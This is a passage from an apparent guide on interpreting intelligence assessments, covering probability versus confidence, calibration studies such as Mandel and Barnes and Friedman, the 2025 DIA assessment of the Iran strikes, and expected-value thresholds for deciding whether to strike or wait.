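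Both experiments stated the three meanings in full sentences, which real assessments rarely do. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no actual case of officials discussing all three. A planner who sees only "low confidence" has to guess which meaning the analyst intended, and Duke's results suggest that many would guess badly.

### Whether a claim can be almost certain with low confidence

Some people in the field doubt that probability and confidence are separate. The National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI calls them "separate but not separable". In its invented examples, the paper accepts as plausible a warning that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, with low confidence. The title of a 2024 article by R. Levine in *Intelligence and National Security* asks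 whether this is "a distinction without a difference".

Friedman and Zeckhauser use examples to distinguish probability from confidence. A doctor can tell a patient that she almost certainly does not have a rare disease, simply because so few people have it. A doctor who has run many tests might give the same probability with far better evidence about this patient. In an example from a Saylor Academy course page, the writer thinks the New England Patriots are very likely to win their next game, but is no expert on football and does not know who they are playing.

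Who is right depends on which meaning of confidence is in use. "Almost certain, low confidence" is close to nonsense if confidence refers to how much new information is likely to change the estimate, or to the range of reasonable opinion. Suppose an analyst puts a claim at 97%. The possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must average 97%, so the chance of a fall to 50% is at most 6%, even if every other outcome is complete certainty that the claim is true. An almost certain claim therefore cannot be very responsive to new information. The range of opinion is limited in the same way, because an analyst who gave serious weight to estimates of 50% could not average them with the others and still reach 97%.

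Under the first meaning, this combination can make sense, but only if the certainty comes from the base rate. The doctor and the football fan each have a base rate that favours their claim, but Sylvania's analysts do not. On any given day almost no country invades another, so near-certainty about an invasion tomorrow would need strong evidence. A planner who sees this combination should ask what the analyst would have said before any reports came in. If the analyst would have said almost the same thing, the judgement may be sound, but the reports have added little to it.

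### Getting to a working number

A planner needs one probability, even if the analysts offer several. Suppose two analysts who seem equally credible have seen the same evidence, and one estimates 40% and the other 80%. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain why the planner should use 60%. It is like drawing a marble from one of two identical-looking urns, where 40% of the marbles are red in one and 80% in the other. The chance of drawing red is half of 40% plus half of 80%, or 60%. If the higher estimate seems twice as credible, it counts twice, and the result is 67%. An estimate from a team ordered to argue against the evidence should count for less, because those orders bias it.

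The same reasoning applies to a range. If nothing favours one end over the other, "between 40% and 80%" should lead to the same choice as "60%". An American "likely", which covers 55–80%, has a midpoint of about 68%. But it is better to ask the analyst for a figure and use the midpoint only as a fallback. For the rockets in the forest, the midpoint of "unlikely" would be about 33%, but the analyst's actual figure was 43%.

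Caution belongs in the judgement of how bad each outcome would be, which is a separate step from estimating how likely it is. Many people instead lower an uncertain estimate to be safe, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that this leads to contradictions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, which implies that they put the chance of red in the unknown urn below 50%. They have the same preference when they bet on black, so they must put black below 50% too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. The direction of the adjustment also depends on the subject. A cautious official lowers the odds of finding a wanted terrorist and raises the odds of a terrorist attack, on evidence of the same quality.

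Averaging analysts' estimates fails when the analysts hold different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the state is secretly importing large quantities of arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each would have gone higher with the other's information. The arms imports multiplied the odds by about 8 and the exercises by about 13, so if the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 84%. The true figure is probably lower, since one innocent cause, such as a modernisation programme, could explain both. Still, a planner should find out what evidence each analyst has seen before averaging their estimates.

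So far the confidence level has not changed the number, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think that it should not. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, published in November by a researcher at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a rule in which it does. The starting point is the base rate. The analyst's own estimate counts as a proposed departure from it, and confidence determines how much of that departure to accept. Confidence here depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise, and how predictable the subject is. As a formula, a rule of this kind looks like this:

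working estimate = base rate + weight × (analyst's estimate − base rate)

The base rate in the rocket example is still 20%. This time an analyst looks only at the tarpaulins, the intercepted call and the tracks, and concludes there is a 70% chance that the rockets are there. The weights below are invented for illustration and do not come from Jackisch.

| Analyst's confidence | Weight | Working estimate |
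|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 65% |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 50% |
| Low | 0.3 | 35% |

Adjusting for low confidence can also raise an estimate. If an analyst sees a 10% chance of a coup, but coups have followed 40% of comparable crises, giving the analyst's estimate a weight of 0.3 and the historical rate a weight of 0.7 yields 31%. Planners who read "low confidence" as "probably false" would be right to doubt the 10% estimate, but only by accident, and those who read it as "ignore this" would not prepare for a coup with a nearly one in three chance of happening.

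The rule suits analysts who skipped the base rate, which Jackisch thinks many underweight. The DDPS, Switzerland's defence department, similarly advises analysts in a handbook on cognitive bias to start from the frequency of similar events. But an analyst who has already done so should not apply the rule as well. The original 43% already combined the base rate with one weak report, so shrinking it again with a weight of 0.3, to 27%, would penalise the same weakness twice. This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Friedman and Zeckhauser, who assume that the analyst's number already takes everything into account.

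### The leaked assessment of Iran's nuclear sites

On the night of June 21, 2025, US aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" them. Within 24 hours DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, had produced a classified first assessment, which it held with low confidence. People familiar with the assessment soon described it to journalists, and it became front-page news.

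*Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear...* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. DIA's analysts found significant damage but thought the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. At Fordo, the entrance had collapsed but the underground infrastructure had survived, as officials had warned it might. The analysts also judged that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes, and that its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact. The assessment was not public, and Trump's lawyer disputed the New York Times's description of it.

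In Defense One's *US strike set back Iran's nuclear effort a few months* (2025), a senior DIA official calls the agency's own report a "preliminary, low confidence assessment" and explains that nobody had yet been able to examine the sites. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* adds that DIA had not coordinated the report with other agencies, and that a full damage assessment typically takes weeks. Confidence was therefore low in all three senses, but responsiveness was the most useful one for a planner. The estimate could easily change within the month, so anyone considering a second strike had good reason to ask when the next version was due.

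The low-confidence label also covered several different judgements. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* explains that damage assessment involves three questions: what the bombs physically damaged, whether the target still works, and how this affects the enemy's wider system. Satellite images are fairly good evidence of a collapsed entrance but reveal much less about machinery under a mountain. The estimate of "a few months" depends on that machinery, the hidden uranium and Iran's plans.

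The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the assessment "flat-out wrong", and the White House press release *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) dismissed contrary reports as fake news. But Defense One's *CIA: fresh evidence shows Iran's nuclear program was "severely damaged"* (2025) quotes Trump as saying of the analysts, "They really didn't know", except that the damage could be limited or very severe. His description is closer to what a low-confidence rating means. But if the analysts did not know, their uncertainty was as much a reason to doubt "obliterated" as to doubt "a few months".

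Rival assessments followed quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, cited a "historically reliable and accurate" source for the view that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, also said rebuilding would take years. Neither published the evidence or gave a confidence level. Ratcliffe described the reliability of his source, which the Admiralty code grades with a letter, but did not rate the credibility of the information, which the code grades separately with a number.

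The two timescales do not necessarily conflict. Just Security points out that Iran might need years to rebuild all three sites, but it does not need all three to make a weapon. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, which the White House quoted in support, thought the strikes had set Iran back "many years" and that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. DIA's analysts thought Iran still had some. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, confirmed that Fordo's centrifuges were no longer operational. This seems to conflict with DIA's reported finding on centrifuges, although a centrifuge can be intact and still not run.

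Early claims of success in two past air campaigns were too high, which gave some reason to doubt the strongest claims here. Just Security reports that in 1991 US commanders thought air power had destroyed nearly half of Iraq's elite armoured divisions, but the ground war showed that many of the tanks still worked. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, but investigators on the ground later confirmed 93 hits and only 26 tanks completely destroyed. These are selected cases, so they do not give a base rate.

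In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon did not publicly tie the decision to the Iran assessment, but many observers did. Analysts elsewhere may have concluded that giving an unwelcome first estimate is risky.

Later evidence supports parts of both accounts. The United States and Israel began a new campaign against Iran at the end of February 2026. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that experts warn the key sites are badly damaged but Iran may still hold enough 60%-enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. This figure may not reflect any new observation, because the roughly 409 kg of 60%-enriched uranium Iran had before the 2025 strikes was also enough for about ten bombs, at roughly 42 kg each.

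By September, attention had moved to another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over a new report on the site. The Pentagon was hurrying to test munitions that might penetrate deeper than the bombs it had used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

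DIA's low-confidence judgement about the uranium has held up fairly well, because the stockpile is still a concern more than a year later. The claim that the strikes had obliterated the whole programme has not held up. The estimate that Iran could recover in "a few months" may never get a fair test, because the bombing resumed about eight months later.

### The origin of COVID-19

US intelligence agencies have reached opposing low-confidence judgements on the origin of COVID-19, a question that more collection may never settle. In January 2025 the CIA said that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though it had low confidence in this and still considered both plausible. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council had earlier favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. If "low confidence" meant "probably false", both explanations would probably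 be false, and there is no obvious third.

According to an online thread, *German Intel Assessment Compared to US Agencies*, Germany's BND put the probability of a research accident at 50–80% based on public information and at 80–95% once it added classified material. It is hard to tell whether the BND was surer than the CIA, because the BND gave probabilities while the CIA gave a confidence level, and the CIA's "more likely" could mean anything from 51% upwards.

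Politicians can also ignore a low rating when the conclusion suits them. The same White House website that carried the attack on DIA's assessment has a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19".

### Questions for the analyst

A planner with ten minutes and an analyst on the phone can recover most of what the label leaves out. These questions are worth asking, roughly in this order:

- **What exactly is the claim, and what is your probability for it as a number?** "Months" for a weapon and "years" for a building are answers to different questions.
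- **Is your confidence low because the evidence is thin, because your colleagues disagree, or because you expect the estimate to change?** The answer may be all three, but one usually matters most for the decision.
- **What would you have said before these reports came in?** If the analyst has not considered a base rate, Jackisch's rule is a reasonable correction.
- **Which parts of the assessment are you surest of?** A low rating on the main conclusion can hide a solid observation that is enough to act on.
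- **Have the people who disagree with you seen the same evidence?** If they have, average the estimates. If they haven't, get them to share it and estimate again.
- **How far could your number move before I have to decide, and what would move it?** "Hardly at all" is a useful answer, even from someone with low confidence.
- **Does the rival assessment have a confidence level, and what is it based on?** If nobody has rated it, the planner should not assume that the rating would be high.

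## How often assessments turn out right

A planner who gets a probability from an analyst still has to decide how far to trust it. One past result is weak evidence of an analyst's judgement. If an analyst gives a 70% chance of an attack and no attack comes, the analyst may have judged badly, or this may be one of the three cases in ten where a sound 70% estimate is followed by no attack. To tell these apart, someone has to record many judgements with their probabilities and check them against what happened.

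### Scoring a record

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match results. Of the statements given a 70% probability, about 70% should prove true. Discrimination is how well a forecaster assigns higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

An analyst can be good at calibration or discrimination without being good at both. Suppose the neighbour moves its rockets into the forest in one tense period out of five. An analyst who writes "20%" every time will be perfectly calibrated in the long run but will never help anyone decide when to worry. A colleague who writes 60% before every move and 40% before every quiet period discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the rockets always move after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. The colleague is more useful, since a planner who knows the record can read 60% as "yes".

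The Brier score measures both qualities together. For each forecast, take the probability as a fraction, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Here are five invented forecasts for one month:

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
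|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's leader attends a summit | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| The neighbour reopens a border crossing | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| The neighbour test-fires a missile | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| The neighbour moves rockets into the forest | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |
| The neighbour calls up reservists | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.94, so the Brier score is 0.94 ÷ 5, or about 0.19. The missile test accounts for two-thirds of the total. If the analyst had given it 60%, the score would have been 0.13. Because errors are squared, confident mistakes worsen the score heavily, and exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. An analyst who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 70% and 0.25 by writing 90%.

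With a longer record, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. A forecaster who gave the base rate every time would get this score, which depends on the questions rather than on skill. Five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, and even ten are not enough. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes ten independent 70% judgements will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time.

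### Two large studies that disagree

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from the unit that writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made the forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts put a figure out of ten beside each forecast in internal reports but left it out of the finished versions. Two experts from outside the unit later checked the outcomes.

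The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is the variance in outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Discrimination accounted for 76% of the variance, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The calibration error was small and came mostly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes removed much of it by replacing 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%, with matching changes at the low end. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 13 points to under 5. They warned other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

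These results leave out 372 forecasts in which the analysts used words such as "could" or "might" and gave no figure, and another 381 whose outcomes were too ambiguous to score. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave the ambiguous cases partial marks, and to 0.097 when they counted the vague forecasts as 50%, which is still very good.

Some of the forecasts also sound easy. One gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, which the base rate nearly settles. But experts had sorted the forecasts by difficulty, and ease does not explain the whole result. For a random pair of harder forecasts, one that came true and one that did not, there is still about a 91% chance that the analysts gave the first a higher probability. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), by the same two researchers, examined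 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found very good calibration and discrimination with some underconfidence.

Jeffrey Friedman, who also worked on the confidence experiments with Zeckhauser, found almost the reverse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four staff colleges and defence schools, drawn from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, and participants were told not to look up the answers.

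Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They had some idea which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Officials were also overconfident when asked for words instead of numbers, since statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

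The officials also tended to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers for such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A planner can run the same check by asking one analyst how likely it is that the rockets have moved, and another how likely it is that they have stayed.

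### Why the two studies disagree

The Canadian analysts forecast events in regions they specialised in. They had time and an agency's resources, and a manager reviewed each forecast, often after other experts had commented. The officials answered a quick survey on topics worldwide. Friedman describes his results as a measure of intuition, and he suggests in a note to his draft that an agency's procedures may correct, or even overcorrect, its staff's natural overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes give a similar explanation. Their analysts had to defend every forecast to sceptical managers and readers, which encourages caution.

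How much each group knew probably matters more than how cautious it sounded. The Canadian analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they were not avoiding firm judgments. They look underconfident largely because they were right so often. As a Policy Options article on the Canadian findings puts it, "It is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time." The officials had much less knowledge to support their numbers.

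The choice of questions matters too. Analysts mostly decide which forecasts go into their reports, while the officials had to answer whatever the survey contained. If a survey happens to include many statements with surprising answers, any group will look overconfident. Friedman's comparisons with two other groups fit this explanation, although they do not prove it:

| Stated probability | True for officials | True for online workers taking one of the same surveys | True for Good Judgment Project volunteers |
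|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of members of the public to forecast world events. Its volunteers were much better calibrated than the officials, but answered different questions. The officials and the online workers, who answered the same questions as each other, did about equally badly.

The Canadian study is a better guide than Friedman's to reviewed assessments from specialists, while Friedman's is better for quick guesses by planners or their colleagues. Friedman advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60% than to 90%, including in advice from others. This is sensible for intuitive estimates but would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. One Canadian unit also doesn't represent every agency, and Friedman cites two smaller studies of US analysts with worse results. Nicholas Miller examined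 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation from national estimates and found serious overconfidence at first, then improvement. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found poor calibration in 99 forecasts, with overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

A little training reduces overconfidence. Friedman gave a randomly selected group of officials a text, which took about two minutes to read, showing how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't read it. Almost all of the improvement came from making less extreme estimates. They still scored worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

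### Whether careful work produces accurate forecasts

Agencies enforce analytic standards partly because they hope to improve forecasts. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested this on 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023 using only open sources. Raters graded each report on seven of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. The average score was 8.2 out of a possible 21. The researchers then searched news archives to see whether each predicted event had happened.

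More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, but the relationship was weak to moderate (a correlation of −0.36, negative because lower scores are better). The difference in rigour was clearer between forecasts on the right side of 50% and those on the wrong side. But roughly a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigour, and some forecasts from rigorous reports failed. Four of the seven standards (describing sources, separating facts from assumptions, considering alternatives, and being relevant to the customer) had no significant relationship with the Brier score, though they may still help a reader see where an assessment is weak.

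About a quarter of the reports gave an even chance. These were less rigorous than the successful forecasts, and the events they covered happened only 28% of the time. In such cases "even chance" may have meant "we don't know", and a planner would have done better to ask for the base rate.

The study cannot show that rigour causes accuracy, because an able trainee may both write better reports and forecast better. The raters were also grading old reports, and any memory of how events turned out could have influenced their grades. The trainees' average Brier score of 0.185 falls between those of the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials, but these scores are not a fair ranking of the three groups, because their questions differed in difficulty.

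### Whether low-confidence judgements are less accurate

None of these studies compares the accuracy of low-, moderate- and high-confidence judgements. Mandel and Barnes recorded each analyst's experience and each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, but no confidence rating. The studies therefore don't show how often low-confidence judgements prove right, and a planner should be wary of anyone who quotes a figure without a source.

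Low-confidence judgements can still be well calibrated. If analysts allow properly for weak evidence, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should happen, whether their confidence is low or high. Weak evidence should instead make them discriminate less well between events that will happen and events that won't, with more of their estimates close to the base rate. The nearest evidence is the Canadian comparison of harder and easier forecasts, in which analysts discriminated somewhat less well on the harder ones but were more underconfident about them. This comparison is only suggestive, because difficulty is not the same as low confidence.

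An agency that kept records of how its assessments turned out could settle the matter. If its low-confidence 70% judgements came true only half the time, planners would have a reason to move such estimates towards the base rate, as Jackisch proposes, and could use the records to work out how far. Friedman notes that US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

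### What readers make of the words

A well-calibrated judgement can still mislead a reader who misunderstands it. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) ran two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. Most non-experts preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about equally split. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative.

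About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when a short task separated the questions. For example, someone might say that "likely" means 80% and a little later put its upper limit at 75%. Both groups also confused probability with confidence. A confidence level should mainly affect how wide a range the reader imagines around an estimate, but it had a larger effect on the estimate itself. Reading "low confidence" as "probably false" is this error.

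Pictures did no better than words in the first test of whether they could avoid some of these problems. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets charts that linked twelve people to an insurgent group. Each link showed its probability with a word or phrase, a shade of grey or the thickness of a line, and participants estimated how likely each person was to be a member. Words conveyed the intended probability better than thickness did, and about as well as shade. When a link appeared twice, participants repeated their estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for shade and 54% for thickness.

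Participants disagreed widely in every format. For the average term, the highest and lowest estimates were 64 points apart. Participants typically read "remote chance", which in Britain means no more than about 5%, as 30%. They typically read "realistic possibility", officially 40% to just under 50%, as 60%. If a British analyst had used that term for the 43% chance of rockets in the forest, the typical participant would have thought the rockets were probably there. These participants were reading English as a foreign language without a list of the official ranges, as many officers in an allied headquarters would be.

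### The case for words, and the reply

Besides the British government's worry about false precision, Dhami and colleagues review several reasons for preferring words to numbers. People find words easier and more natural, some analysts regard their work as an art, and readers must be comfortable with numbers to use them. Jeremy Levin, writing in the same journal issue as Manger and van der Weide, makes the more basic objection that analysts often have little data and few comparable cases, so a numerical probability may not reflect how they reached their conclusion. Levin wants analysts to map out their arguments and use them to judge how certain the conclusion is.

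Mapping an argument is a good way to find its weak points, but the planner still needs a rough probability for the conclusion to weigh it against the possible harms of acting. An analyst can give that probability as a range, such as "55 to 70%". An analyst who chooses "likely" from an official list is also committing to a range, but the reader may not know what it is. Printing the ranges next to the text should help, although *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often ignore such guidelines. Analysts can use numbers in practice, as the Canadian unit did for almost seven years.

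Expressing probabilities in words can also undermine an analyst's neutrality. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. "There is a realistic possibility of attack" sounds like advice to prepare, whereas a planner who is told "43%" can decide whether to prepare without that implied advice.

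*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numbers in experiments were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This runs against some critics' fear that precise figures will bias the officials who read them. But using numbers magnified participants' overconfidence when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially among those who were worst at the task. Numbers therefore work best when they come from analysts who regularly learn how their past estimates turned out.

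### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Friedman gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The estimate may have been flawed, or the general may have been unlucky.

Bayes' rule shows how much the defeat should count. Suppose a reviewer was 80% sure beforehand that the general's estimate was sound, and thought the true chance of winning was 30% if it was not. The chance of defeat was then 30% if the estimate was sound and 70% if it was not. After the defeat, the odds that the estimate was sound fall from 4:1 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%. The reviewer should trust the general less but still think the estimate was probably sound.

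A failed prediction of near-certainty is much stronger evidence against an agency. If an agency says 97% and is wrong, and the alternative was that nobody could have done better than 50%, the same reviewer's trust should fall from 80% to about 19%. A fair critic therefore needs to know the stated probability before deciding whether an agency has failed. If the agency wrote only that something "might" happen, it will be hard to show whether it was right or wrong.

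Successes need as much scrutiny as failures. A planner who ignores a 30% chance of attack will see no attack seven times out of ten, and may mistake this for good judgement. Tetlock found that experts tend to take full credit for judgements that look wise afterwards and explain away their failures. Acting on a warning can also change the outcome. If a government reinforces its border after a warning and the neighbour then calls off its attack, the warning will look like a false alarm.

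*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) examines three tests that agencies use: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. None is sufficient alone. The Dutch reports show that an analysis can pass one of the first two tests and fail the other, and an accurate assessment may make no difference because a leader ignored it. Many agencies prefer to review cases one at a time, but *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, warns that experts in other complex fields have often drawn the wrong lessons from such reviews.

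A fair review starts with the documents from before the event. Reviewers use them to establish what evidence the analysts had, what more the analysts could have collected in time, and what probability and confidence they reported. Reviewers then look separately at which options the planner had, what the consequences of each would have been if the assessment proved wrong, and whether the planner asked about the assessment's weak points. Where possible, some reviewers should grade the decision before they learn the result. They should also examine similar decisions that turned out well, because a flaw that appears just as often in the successes may not explain the failure.

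## Deciding whether to act, wait or collect more

A planner who has a working probability still needs to decide whether it is high enough to act on. That threshold varies between decisions because it depends on what the planner could gain and lose. The choice between acting now and waiting also depends on how much the probability could change before the chance to act disappears.

### The action threshold

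Suppose the planner is considering an air strike on the forest. Call the gain from striking when the rockets are there B, and the cost of striking when they are not C. The planner measures both against doing nothing, which counts as zero. B therefore includes the damage that the rockets would otherwise have done, and C includes dead woodcutters and a neighbour with a new grievance. If p is the probability that the rockets are there, then

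expected value of striking = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero whenever p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). That figure is the action threshold.

If B is 100 and C is 50, the threshold is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. If the planner rounds the analyst's 43% down to 40%, striking is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. Striking would therefore still be better than doing nothing, even though American analysts would call the claim "unlikely".

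The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If the harm from a mistaken strike equals the benefit of a correct one, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit and falls to 10% if the harm is a ninth of the benefit.

Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but a planner can use the formula in reverse to find the ratio between them that a decision implies. Someone who would strike at 40% but not at 30% is treating the harm of a mistaken strike as between 43% and 67% of the benefit of a correct one. If that range seems wrong, the planner should reconsider the decision.

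### What waiting is worth

The planner can also wait for a sensor, such as a radar aircraft due over the forest tomorrow. Suppose it reports "yes" 80% of the time when rockets are there and 20% of the time when they are not. The rockets are there in 40 of 100 situations like this one, and the sensor reports "yes" in 32 of those 40. It also reports "yes" in 12 of the other 60. A "yes" is therefore right in 32 cases out of 44, which raises the estimate from 40% to 73%. A "no" is wrong in 8 cases out of 56, which lowers the estimate to 14%.

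Since 14% is below the threshold and 73% is above it, the planner should strike only on a "yes". Over the 100 situations, that gives 32 correct strikes and 12 mistaken ones, for an average value of 26 per situation. Striking today is worth 10, so the value of information is 16. This is the loss avoided by preventing mistaken strikes, minus the value lost when a wrong "no" prevents a few correct ones.

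Waiting is a mistake if the opportunity is likely to vanish in the meantime. If the chance of losing it is q, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 26, which is more than 10 as long as q is below about 62%. This assumes the planner will know when the opportunity has gone. If the rockets could be moved unnoticed after the sensor's report, the planner might bomb an empty forest, and q would have to be below about 33% for waiting to be worthwhile.

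| What the planner is waiting for | Worth of waiting if the opportunity lasts | Highest acceptable chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain knowledge | 40 | 75% |
| The sensor described above | 26 | 62% |
| A weak sensor ("yes" 55% of the time if true, 45% if false) | 10 | none |
| Nothing new | 10 | none |

The weak sensor would move the estimate to 45% or 35%, both above the threshold for striking. The planner would strike either way, so the report has no value for this decision. Before asking for more collection, it helps to work out what each possible answer would change.

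Two planners can therefore have the same low-confidence estimate of 40% and still need to act differently. A planner with a useful sensor on the way should usually wait, but one who has no way to learn more should strike now, because waiting only risks losing the target.

### Whether confidence should change anything else

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that once planners have accounted for responsiveness, confidence should not affect the choice. The strike is worth 10 whether the 40% comes from a long record or from one railway worker's report and a guess. The analyst's doubts about the likelihood ratio gave a range of 33% to 56%, and the strike would still roughly break even at 33%.

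Most people instead prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg used urns to show that this preference leads to contradictory probabilities, and the same thing can happen in a headquarters. Suppose a cautious planner treats the 40% chance that the rockets are present as 27% because the evidence is thin, and cancels the strike. The next day the planner must decide whether to send a convoy past the forest, which is safe only if the rockets are absent. For the same reason, the planner cuts the 60% chance of absence to 45%. The two figures add up to 72%, but they should add up to 100% because the rockets must be either present or absent.

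The planner may have good reasons for caution, but those reasons belong in B and C. If a failed strike might bring down the government, C is higher than 50. If C is 70, the threshold is 41%, so a planner with an estimate of 40% can hold fire without changing it.

Weak evidence deserves more attention when several decisions depend on it. Suppose ten planned strikes all rely on reports from one agent. Each report has a 60% chance of being right if the agent is good and a 20% chance if not. The planner thinks the two equally likely, so each report has a 40% chance of being right, and the ten strikes together are worth 100 on average. But because the reports share a source, many are likely to be wrong together. The strikes are worth an average of 400 if the agent is good and −200 if the agent is bad. The planner would do better to strike one site first and see what is there. This is another case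 of responsiveness, in which the first strike supplies the new information.

### Evidence that others can check

Another objection is that a government needs more than a favourable bet before it kills people. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this with a criminal trial. Jurors must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is a matter of probability, but they also may not rely on hearsay, and in most US criminal trials they must all agree. Rules on evidence exist because people can become convinced of someone's guilt without reliable grounds. Many scholars think the use of force should meet a similar standard.

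Part of this argument fits into the calculation. Suppose a government cannot show its evidence and would lose 30 in public support by striking, whether or not the rockets are there. The strike then gains 70 if the claim is true and loses 80 if it is false, so the threshold rises from 33% to 53%. At 40%, the planner should hold fire. In the survey of officials at the National War College, the reliability of the evidence had its largest effect on whether they thought an action would be hard to defend in public, which suggests that many of them thought unreliable evidence would lead to this kind of loss.

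Someone who thinks it morally wrong to bomb people on a hunch will not change their mind because acting on the hunch has a positive expected value. A rule against acting on hunches does protect against leaders who talk themselves into certainty. But refusing to act can get people killed too, and an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it by hiding one essential piece of evidence. Planners who follow the rule also need to be careful about what counts as evidence, because a secret source may be excellent but impossible to show, while a photograph that looks convincing in public may prove little.

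A government can reasonably require more proof before acting on a claim, but it should say so. If officials instead lower the probability they assign to the claim, nobody can tell whether they doubted it or wanted more proof.

### The raid on Abbottabad

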